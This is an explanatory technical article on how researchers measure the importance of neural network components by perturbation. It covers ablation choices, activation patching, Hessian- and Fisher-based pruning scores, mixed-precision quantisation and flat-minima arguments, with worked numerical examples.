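# Perturbation sensitivity as a measure of component importance in deep neural networks

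## What sensitivity and importance mean in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters through repeated small corrections on examples. Nobody assigns a purpose to any of them, so a trained network comes without a description of what each part does. Perturbation analysis is a family of methods for working this out. A researcher changes one part of the network, leaves the rest alone, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, researchers usually conclude that the part is important.

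That conclusion needs care because the size of the change depends on how the researcher disturbed the part and what they then measured. People also use "important" for several properties that need not occur together. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, a paper on how best to simulate removing a part, Li and Janson (2024) admit that neither they nor their predecessors define the word with full precision.

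### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same once training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes from an input, so they differ from one input to the next. A *neuron* is a unit that produces one activation, and neurons are arranged in *layers*. A simple layer multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on.

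A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for it. Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, lay out the standard design. Each layer contains an attention module, whose *attention heads* carry information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector that comes in. Each adds to it:

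vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, it equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution and keep the rest of the sum, but this changes the input to every later layer, so the later contributions usually change too. The model uses the final vector to compute a *logit*, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

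The *loss* is a number for how wrong the output is. For a language model it is normally minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The *gradient* lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and training moves the weights downhill along it. At a point where training has settled the slopes are close to zero, and what remains is *curvature*, the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. If one weight moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by roughly

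slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

The matrix of all the second derivatives, one for each pair of weights, is the *Hessian*.

### What fixes a sensitivity score

A *component* is any part of a network that researchers can disturb separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction in activation space or a token position. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to weights, activations or inputs, ranging from faint noise to complete removal. *Sensitivity* is how much the output or the loss changes under a perturbation of a specified kind and size.

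A component's sensitivity is defined only for a perturbation of stated kind and size. *SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023), a study of how to rank the layers of image classifiers and other networks, defines a layer's importance as the negative of the average distance between the outputs of the perturbed and original networks. The perturbation is part of this formula, so a layer has no score until someone chooses a perturbation.

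Measuring importance also requires choosing what counts as one component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 components in the language models they studied when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the units were single MLP neurons instead. Removing an attention head or a whole MLP is a far larger intervention than removing one neuron, so the resulting scores are not comparable.

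Researchers usually choose a disturbance that imitates an event they care about. Yvinec and colleagues used three kinds. They set a random share of weights or activations to zero, which resembles pruning (deleting parts of a network to make it smaller). They added Gaussian noise, small random amounts drawn from a bell curve, which resembles quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits). They also made large changes to a few values, as a memory fault does when it flips a bit. A layer may be robust to one of these disturbances and sensitive to another.

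A component's apparent importance also depends on how the change in output is measured. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and a single rival the other 0.4, and a perturbation shifts the split to 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy stays the same because the correct token still ranks first. The loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36, which suggests that the component was making the prediction worse. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new distribution lies from the original by summing p × log(p/q) over the tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. It rises from 0 to about 0.02, and a shift the other way would also have raised it. Li and Janson prefer to compare the perturbed model with its own original output, partly because a comparison with correct answers can leave out mechanisms that lower performance on the task but still shape what the model does.

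Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They generally trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers more than probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that varying the disturbance and the measure on the same models and tasks changed which components appeared important.

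### Removing a component, with a worked example

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution. The later layers still need some number as input, so the researcher has to put a value in the gap. Li and Janson set out the common options:

- *Zero ablation* replaces the component's value with zero.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average over a set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the value the component took on another input, picked at random.

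A very small network is enough to make these disagree. Let its last step be

output = 10 × h1 + h2

where h1 is 3 on every input, and h2 is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The output is then 31 or 29. The table gives the typical change in the output (the root mean square) under four perturbations.

| Perturbation | Applied to h1 | Applied to h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
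| Zero ablation | 30 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 0 | 1.4 |

Noise in h1 changes the output ten times as much as equal noise in h2, because the last step multiplies h1 by ten. Curvature also ranks h1 above h2. If the loss is the squared distance from the original output, its curvature is 200 with respect to h1 and 2 with respect to h2. If a later step sorts inputs by whether the output is above 30, the noise in h1 cuts its accuracy to about 84 per cent, while the same noise in h2 leaves it at almost 100 per cent. Yet h1 carries no information about the input, because only h2 differs between the two kinds of input.

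h1 looks vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the two methods remove different things. Zero ablation removes the constant 30 that h1 supplies, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only variation with the input, which h1 doesn't have. An engineer who wanted a smaller network could replace all the machinery that computes h1 with the number 30, but deleting it without that replacement would make every output wrong.

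Changing the measurement can also reverse the conclusion, even when the ablation stays the same. Suppose we measure the gap between the outputs for the two kinds of input, which is 2 in the intact network. Setting h2 to zero reduces the gap to 0. Setting h1 to zero gives outputs of +1 and −1, so the gap is still 2 and h1 looks useless by this measure, even under zero ablation.

Large networks can have the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on removing unwanted behaviours from models, points out that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, so inserting it effectively sends a strong and odd signal. In a transformer, that signal travels down the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a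 head that is irrelevant to a task may push later, relevant components outside the range they operated in during training, which makes the irrelevant head look important.

Li and Janson separate two effects that replacing a value can have. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the original value carried, and *spoofing* is the introduction of false information by the new value. The h2 column shows both. Mean ablation replaces +1 or −1 with 0, a value that fits neither kind of input, and the typical change is 1. Resample ablation inserts the wrong sign half of the time, which raises the typical change to 1.4 although it removes no more information. The difference can be much larger. Li and Janson describe a classifier with two possible inputs that relies wholly on one component. If the classifier loses that component's information and assigns equal probability to the two labels, its loss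 is log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the component's value from the other input, it assigns all its probability to the wrong label, and its loss is infinite.

They propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component with whichever constant increases the error least, to minimize spoofing. In the example, that constant is the mean. This is always the case when the output depends linearly on the component and the error is squared, but real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor substitute for the optimal constant.

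### Necessity, sufficiency, and places to edit or train

*Functional importance* is how much a component contributes to what the network does, and the phrase is too loose to use without a qualifier.

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measure a layer's necessity as the loss with the layer bypassed minus the loss of the intact model. Because removing almost any component reduces a network's capacity, Li and Subramani compare each targeted ablation with the ablation of a random set that has the same number and mix of component types. If accuracy is 90 per cent in the intact model, 80 after the random ablation and 35 after the targeted one, their necessity score is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. They also ask whether the components are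 *specific* to the task, since a component may be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for all of them.

A component is *sufficient* if restoring or inserting it alone brings the behaviour back. The standard test is *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a single activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the answer. To test necessity, the researcher copies a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Rome" disappears.

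Testing whether a component is necessary and testing whether it is sufficient can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is sufficient, and corrupting either does no harm because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the necessity test in the second case would wrongly conclude that A and B do not matter.

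*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of both tests. When intervening on a component changes a behaviour, this shows only that the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested, not that the component is *the* mechanism of the behaviour or that the effect will hold on new kinds of input.

Someone who wants to alter a model also needs to know where a change will do what they intend and little else. In the small network above, raising every output by 5 takes a shift of only 0.5 in h1 but a shift of 5 in h2, so the smaller edit is to h1, the component that carries no information. Raising the output for only one kind of input requires using h2. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models that fail on misspelt text.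 The layer "responsible" for a failure could be the one whose activations the typos change most, the one where restoring clean activations recovers the answer, or the one where a small trained add-on repairs the damage. They measured all three and found that the peaks fell at different layers. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that finding a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

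A layer's usefulness as a place to train is another kind of importance. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and updating only some layers is often worthwhile. Abbes and colleagues call a layer *plastic* if fine-tuning changes its weights a lot, and in every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters, the plastic layers tended to be the less necessary ones. *GRASS* (2026), a memory-efficient fine-tuning method, instead scores layers by the average size of their gradients, and those scores vary with the task and change during training. The best layers to train also depend on how the new data differ from the old. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that image classifiers adapted best to corrupted pictures when only the first block of layers changed, and best to altered labels when only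 the last layer did.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models produce their behaviour, often use ablation scores as evidence of what a component does. Under zero ablation, a head can appear responsible for a skill even if it adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input.

Compression requires only a narrower measure of importance. An engineer choosing how many digits to keep in each layer needs to know how the output responds to small rounding errors, and sensitivity to noise approximately measures this, even if it reveals nothing about function. Sensitivity is similarly useful for protecting against hardware faults. The baseline safeguard runs every computation twice and compares the results, which takes a lot of compute in a large network, so Yvinec and colleagues want to know which layers most need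 duplication. In the small network, duplication would be most useful for h1.

Model editing changes a stored fact or an unwanted behaviour without retraining the whole model. It depends on the value of a place as a site for intervention, which engineers often infer from some other score. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar inference to choose which layers to fine-tune. Its hypothesis is that the layers most vital to a task are those where reducing precision hurts performance most and restoring it recovers the most performance. The method thus infers a layer's necessity and sufficiency from its sensitivity to rounding, and then infers its value as a place to train. Each step is an empirical claim that could be false for a given model.

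## Scoring weights and layers by gradient and curvature

The most direct way to find out how much a weight matters is to delete it and measure the loss again. A network with a billion weights would need a billion such measurements, so researchers usually estimate the change in loss from derivatives computed at the trained weights. These estimates are good for small changes to the weights but can be poor for deletions, which are often not small.

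### Predicting the cost of deleting a weight

Let g_i be the slope of the loss with respect to weight w_i, and let H_ij be the entries of the Hessian. If each weight w_i changes by an amount d_i, a Taylor expansion of the loss to second order gives

change in loss ≈ Σ g_i d_i + ½ Σ H_ii d_i² + ½ Σ H_ij d_i d_j

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Deleting w_i means setting d_i = −w_i and leaving every other weight alone, so

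cost of deleting w_i ≈ −g_i w_i + ½ H_ii w_i²

The size of the first term, *gradient times weight*, is a common importance score because it requires only the weight and its gradient, which standard backpropagation computes. Its weakness is that training drives the average gradient towards zero for every weight. *HAWQ* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the parabola y = ½ax². The slope at the bottom is zero for every value of a, but the same disturbance to x raises y more when a is larger.

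Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, therefore kept only the second term:

score of w_i = ½ H_ii w_i²

This assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient is zero; that deleting several weights increases the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone; and that the loss is close to quadratic as the weight goes from w_i to zero. Computing every H_ii takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The procedure is to train the network, delete some low-scoring weights, retrain, and repeat.

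The score and the curvature can rank weights differently. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with curvature 100, and another is 2 with curvature 1. Their scores are ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 and ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, so deleting the second weight raises the loss four times as much, even though its curvature is a hundred times smaller. Changing each weight by 0.01 instead raises the loss by 0.005 for the first and 0.00005 for the second. An engineer should therefore store the first weight more precisely, but delete it sooner.

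A small change to the formula can reverse the order again. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026), which studies pruned image classifiers that must handle corrupted pictures, divides the predicted increase in loss by |w_i|, the distance the weight moves to reach zero. The resulting score is proportional to H_ii |w_i|, which is 10 for the first weight and 2 for the second. It estimates the increase per unit of distance rather than the total increase, which Optimal Brain Damage estimates.

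Le Cun and colleagues tested their score on a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in training error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30 per cent of the parameters, after which the true error diverged from the prediction. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights first did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights first. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 parameters and keep almost the same performance on training and test data.

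They also used the scores to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, and found that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50 per cent on new data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Whether the layer was necessary therefore depends on whether performance is measured by squared error or by the number of misclassified digits.

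### Weights that compensate for each other

The assumption that increases in loss add up across removals can fail badly even in a tiny network. Suppose the output is 1 + a − b and the target is 1, so the loss is ½(1 + a − b − 1)². When a = b = 5, the loss is zero. Removing a changes the output to −4, and removing b changes it to 6. Either removal alone raises the loss to 12.5, but removing both leaves the loss at zero because the output is 1 again.

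Optimal Brain Damage gives the correct 12.5 for each weight but predicts 25 for the pair because it omits the cross term. Here H_ab is −1, so the cross term for deleting both weights is −1 × 5 × 5 = −25, and the true total is zero.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the cross terms and let the remaining weights adjust. Their method, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, looks for the set of changes d that minimises ½ dᵀHd while forcing d_i = −w_i. The standard tool for a constrained minimum is a Lagrange multiplier λ:

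1. Setting the derivative of ½ dᵀHd + λ(d_i + w_i) to zero gives Hd = −λe_i, where e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere.
2. Hence d = −λH⁻¹e_i, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
3. The constraint d_i = −w_i requires λ = w_i / [H⁻¹]_ii.
4. Substituting back into ½ dᵀHd gives the score w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii).

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_ii equals 1/H_ii and the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. The vector d also specifies how to change every other weight after the deletion.

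In the two-weight example the Hessian has no inverse, because changing a and b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. With 10⁻⁴, the score of a drops from 12.5 to about 0.0025, and their method moves b from 5 to almost 0 to compensate for removing a. So a is necessary only if b stays fixed. Explaining the trained network requires the score with b fixed, but someone who wants a smaller network can use the score with b free.

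Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Every Hessian they examined was far from diagonal. They trained a nine-weight network on XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and compared three methods of choosing a weight to delete. Deleting by magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight, and only Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice left a network that could still compute XOR without retraining. When they repeated the training from other starting points, Optimal Brain Surgeon was right every time, while the two simpler methods were right only sometimes. On three benchmark tasks based on logical rules, it matched the accuracy of an existing network using 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39.

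The full Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so for large networks researchers use approximations or score whole layers.

### Noise, rounding and the trace of the Hessian

Gaussian noise, the stand-in for rounding, fits into the same expansion. Suppose that each weight receives an independent error with mean zero and variance s². Taking the average of the Taylor expansion over this noise removes two of its three terms. The gradient term vanishes because the average of d_i is zero, and the cross terms vanish because independent errors are uncorrelated. The average of d_i² is s², which leaves

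expected rise in loss ≈ (s²/2) × Σ H_ii

The sum of the diagonal entries is the *trace* of the Hessian. The same algebra works for activations. In the small network of the previous section, the curvature with respect to h1 was 200, so noise with standard deviation 0.1 should produce a squared change of ½ × 0.01 × 200 = 1, as we found.

When weights are rounded to evenly spaced values, the error variance is the squared step size divided by 12. Storing a weight with one fewer bit roughly doubles the step size, so it roughly quadruples the predicted damage.

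Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) base a training method on the formula in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*. They add noise to the raw attention scores during fine-tuning, which penalises a large trace and should make the model tolerate rounding better. The results at 4 bits were mixed. With one quantisation method, the average accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-3B rose from 60.34 to 62.62 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.25 to 60.15 per cent.

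Nobody needs to write out the Hessian to find its trace. Draw a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

zᵀHz = Σ H_ii + Σ H_ij z_i z_j

The second sum, over pairs of different weights, averages to zero, so the mean of zᵀHz over many random vectors is the trace. For the two-weight example, z = (1, 1) gives 0 and z = (1, −1) gives 4, and their average, 2, is the trace. The product Hz is the gradient of the single number g·z, so a second round of backpropagation computes it directly. In *HAWQ-V2*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019) found that 50 random vectors were enough for a stable estimate. They scored all 54 blocks of the image classifier ResNet50 in half an hour on four graphics processors.

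### The Fisher information as a substitute

Second derivatives are expensive, and away from a minimum some H_ii can be negative, which is awkward for a score. The *Fisher information* needs only first derivatives. For a single weight it is

F_ii = average of (slope of log p with respect to w_i)²

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the average runs over inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their second derivatives add up to 0. It follows that the average second derivative of −log p equals the average squared slope. When a trained model's probabilities match the data well, the Fisher information is therefore close to the Hessian of the loss.

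For a small change d in the weights, ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix, approximates the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs. This holds even for a poorly trained model, because the divergence is always at its minimum of zero when d = 0. A Fisher score therefore estimates how much a weight affects the output, whether or not the effect is helpful.

In practice, many researchers simplify further by using the correct labels from the data instead of answers drawn from the model, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Ueno and colleagues also square the average gradient of a batch instead of squaring each example's gradient separately, because this takes less computation. The two results can differ greatly. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0.

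*Elastic weight consolidation* uses the Fisher information to protect old skills. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, the new training tends to overwrite weights that A relied on. The method adds a penalty:

total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σ F_ii (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the weight's value after task A, F_ii comes from A's data, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 1, the penalty is the diagonal estimate of how much A's loss would rise. The score reflects how much moving a weight would raise the loss, which is different from how much deleting it would. Deleting a weight that is already zero leaves the loss unchanged, but the weight may have a large F_ii, in which case the penalty keeps it near zero.

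### Evidence from quantisation

*Mixed-precision quantisation* stores some layers with more bits than others. If each of 50 layers can have 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so engineers need a score to decide how many bits to give each layer.

In the original HAWQ, Dong and colleagues scored each block of layers by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, divided by the number of weights in the block. As a control, they reversed the ranking on Inception-V3, an image classifier, giving the most bits to the blocks with the lowest scores. After retraining, accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the reversed ranking and about 74.3 with the proper one, even though the reversed network was larger, so the ranking did reflect which blocks were more sensitive to rounding.

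The largest eigenvalue measures curvature in only one direction. HAWQ-V2 gives the example of 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². Both functions have a largest eigenvalue of 200, but their traces are 202 and 398, and the second is clearly more sensitive to a change in y. HAWQ-V2 scores each layer by multiplying its average eigenvalue by its squared rounding error. At the same model size, Inception-V3 reached 75.68 per cent with this method, against 75.52 with the original. The gap is small, and HAWQ-V2 also chose the bits automatically instead of by hand, so the result is weak evidence that using the trace helped. The supporting theorem assumes that the rounding error is equally large along every eigenvector, which may not hold for real rounding.

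Recent methods for language models keep the same basic formula, error size times curvature, and refine how they estimate it. The query, key and value matrices of an attention module all receive the same input, so a score based only on input activations must rank them equally. *KronQ* (2026) multiplies the trace of an activation matrix by the trace of a gradient matrix, which can separate them. *MXSens* (2026) applies Hessian-based scores to columns of weights as well as whole layers, and assigns each 8, 6 or 4 bits.

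Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *LIRQuant*. They scored each activation channel, meaning one entry of the activation vector, by curvature times rounding variance. They then applied a fixed rotation to only some of the channels entering the attention modules of LLaMA-3-8B. The rotation spreads extreme values across channels, which reduces rounding error. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 11.85 with plain 4-bit rounding. Rotating the top-scoring 10 per cent of channels lowered it to 8.35, while rotating the other 90 per cent lowered it only to 11.76.

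The harm from quantising a layer depends on more than the size of the rounding error. *Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined scores that count extreme weights, which stretch the rounding grid and make every step coarser. Some layers with few extreme weights still degraded badly when quantised. This fits the formula, since a small error can do a lot of damage where curvature is high. The paper's alternative adds a measure of how much structure each weight matrix contains. At an average of 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.16 per cent on a set of science questions with this method and 41.87 per cent with an outlier score, compared with 57.76 per cent for the uncompressed model.

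### How well cheap scores recover a measured ranking

Success in compression is only indirect evidence for a score, because retraining and the rounding method also affect the result. Yvinec and colleagues built a benchmark that compares scores with measured sensitivity. They trained small networks on a two-class toy problem, disturbed each layer in turn, and recorded the true ranking of the layers. A score counted as correct only if it reproduced the whole ranking. A random guess is correct half the time with two layers and one time in 720 with six.

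The table gives the percentage of exactly correct rankings for each score when Gaussian noise disturbed the weights. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the weights. GradCam++ combines powers of the gradient with the weights. Skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

| Type of network | Weight size | Gradient | Gradient × weight | SmoothGrad | GradCam++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
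| Plain layers | 42 | 68 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| With skip connections | 23 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 71 |
| Transformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 10 |

The best scores reached 43 per cent, averaged over all networks and disturbances. None did well on transformers, a serious limitation because most language models are transformers. The benchmark included no score that uses the Hessian, so it does not show whether curvature-based scores would have done better.

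An imperfect ranking can still be useful. Yvinec and colleagues ranked ResNet-50's layers and gave 5 bits to the top third, 4 to the middle third and 3 to the rest. With one rounding method, ranking by gradient gave 69.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.4 for 4 bits in every layer and 41.4 for ranking by weight size. With a better rounding method, the gradient ranking barely helped, raising accuracy from 73.98 to 74.05 per cent.

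### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Deleting the smallest weights is the oldest pruning rule and takes the least computation. It treats curvature as equal for all weights, so ½ H_ii w_i² depends only on a weight's size. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. Their "neurons" are single weights, which they sorted by absolute size and divided into ten equal groups. They perturbed the weights in three ways: setting them to zero, adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and multiplying or dividing in proportion to the weight.

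To test deletion, they zeroed weights one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. At most about 25 per cent of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose deletion did the most damage. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 per cent, so a weight's size is only weakly informative. They caution that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes the ranking by accuracy unreliable and could by itself lower the overlap.

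Disturbing whole groups gave a much stronger link. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, for the classifier ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 picture set:

| Perturbation | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Dividing the weights changes large ones by larger amounts, so the second row partly reflects the design of the test. Adding a fixed amount is the fairer comparison, but it still moves all the weights in a group in the same direction at once, so the result includes the cross terms between weights as well as their individual curvatures.

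Chen and colleagues also set each group to zero, kept it there, and retrained the other weights. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 after losing the tenth with the largest weights, but recovered from the loss of any other tenth. When the researchers divided the largest tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent, and that most large weights were replaceable. This pattern resembles the "super weights" in language models, single weights whose removal can ruin the output. A network can thus be sensitive to a shift in a weight, yet do without that weight after retraining. The study reports no estimates of variation between runs. Weight size is also an unreliable basis for comparing layers, since rescaling can change it without changing the network's outputs.

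### Where the expansion breaks down

A nonzero gradient can reverse the sign of the predicted change in loss. For a weight of 2 with curvature 1 and gradient 1.5, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 2, but the full second-order estimate is −1.5 × 2 + 2 = −1, a decrease. This can happen when training stops early, or when a researcher scores a finished model on a task other than the one it was trained on. Measuring the KL divergence from the original output avoids the problem, because its gradient at the unperturbed weights is exactly zero.

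Large steps cause a different failure. Suppose the output is tanh(w), which levels off near 1 for large w, and w = 5 gives exactly the right answer. Under the loss ½(tanh(w) − tanh(5))², the curve is so flat at w = 5 that Optimal Brain Damage assigns the weight a score of about 0.0000004. Deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.5, over a million times more. The score is accurate for small changes around w = 5, but deletion moves the weight to 0, outside the flat region.

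Yvinec and colleagues saw a related effect with memory faults, which change weights much more than rounding does. The plain gradient was one of their best scores for rounding but the worst for identifying which layers needed protection from faults. *Integrated gradients* is meant to account for large steps by adding up gradients at several points as the weights shrink to zero. On the ranking benchmark it averaged 36 per cent, below the plain gradient's 43 per cent.

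Compressing a whole model involves both interactions and large steps. *ScaleBITS* (2026) reports that derivatives taken at full precision no longer describe the loss accurately after aggressive quantisation. It therefore measures sensitivity under realistic conditions, by restoring one layer of a 3-bit model to 16 bits and measuring the change in loss. The results vary by model family, with unusually sensitive layers near the beginning or end of Llama3 and Qwen3 but not of Gemma2.

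A model has only dozens of layers, so measuring each layer's sensitivity directly is often practical, unlike measuring that of each weight. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) scores layers by the KL divergence between outputs, which requires only forward passes and no derivatives. The method is designed for models that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which process a sequence by updating a running summary. Using these scores to choose which layers keep higher precision reduced one 1.4-billion-parameter state-space model from 5.2 to 1.4 gigabytes without measurably worsening perplexity.

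## Flat and sharp minima, and how rescaling reverses a ranking of layers

Researchers also use curvature to explain why some trained networks *generalise* (do well on data outside the training set) while others that fit the training data equally well do not. A *minimum* is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. The loss rises slowly as the weights move away from a *flat* minimum and quickly as they move away from a *sharp* one. The flat-minima hypothesis is that flat minima generalise better.

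This idea does not carry over to individual layers. A layer's curvature depends on the scale of its weights, which can change without changing what the network computes, so a sharp layer is not necessarily an important one.

### Flatness as a short description

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed a training method that searches for flat minima. The longer version, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber prefer such regions because they allow a short *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a network down. Their paper *Nonlinear ICA Through Low-Complexity Autoencoders* explains that weights in a flat region need little precision, so a few bits are enough.

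To work out the saving for a single weight, suppose that it lies between −8 and 8 and that we accept a rise in loss of 0.005. With curvature 1, the weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction, because ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. That leaves 80 distinguishable values, which take just over 6 bits to encode. With curvature 100, the tolerance is only 0.01, which leaves 800 values and requires almost 10 bits.

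Short descriptions are linked to generalisation because k bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ different networks. When there are few candidates, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck. So if a network with a short description fits the data, it probably reflects a real pattern.

### The large-batch experiments

Much of the modern interest in flatness comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, typically 32 to 512, and uses it to update the weights. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but the resulting networks tend to do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues found that large-batch training tended to end at sharp minima and small-batch training at flat ones. They attributed this to the noise in small-batch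 gradient estimates, which pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones.

Batch size also changes how many updates a network receives. One pass through 50,000 images takes 500 updates with batches of 100, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the poorer generalisation of large-batch training to this difference. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), such experiments closed the gap completely by adjusting the number of updates, and other researchers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. Sharpness may still accompany poor generalisation, as *Train longer, generalize better* acknowledges in restating the earlier findings, but the large-batch results don't establish that sharpness is the cause.

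### Training for flatness

A more direct test is to train for flatness and see whether generalisation improves. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method by Foret and colleagues, replaces the ordinary loss L(w) with the worst loss nearby:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + d) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the change d, and ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact maximum would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step:

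1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Take d = ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ in the direction of steepest increase.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + d.
4. Go back to w and use this second gradient for the update.

Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. For small ρ, the effect is close to adding the penalty ρ‖g‖ to the loss.

SAM has improved many image classifiers, but Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that it often made language models worse, even with twice the computation. They traced this to the two ways sharpness can fall. Either the network's function becomes smoother or the network becomes more confident. With two possible answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of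 one answer. The curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, whether or not the confident answer is correct.

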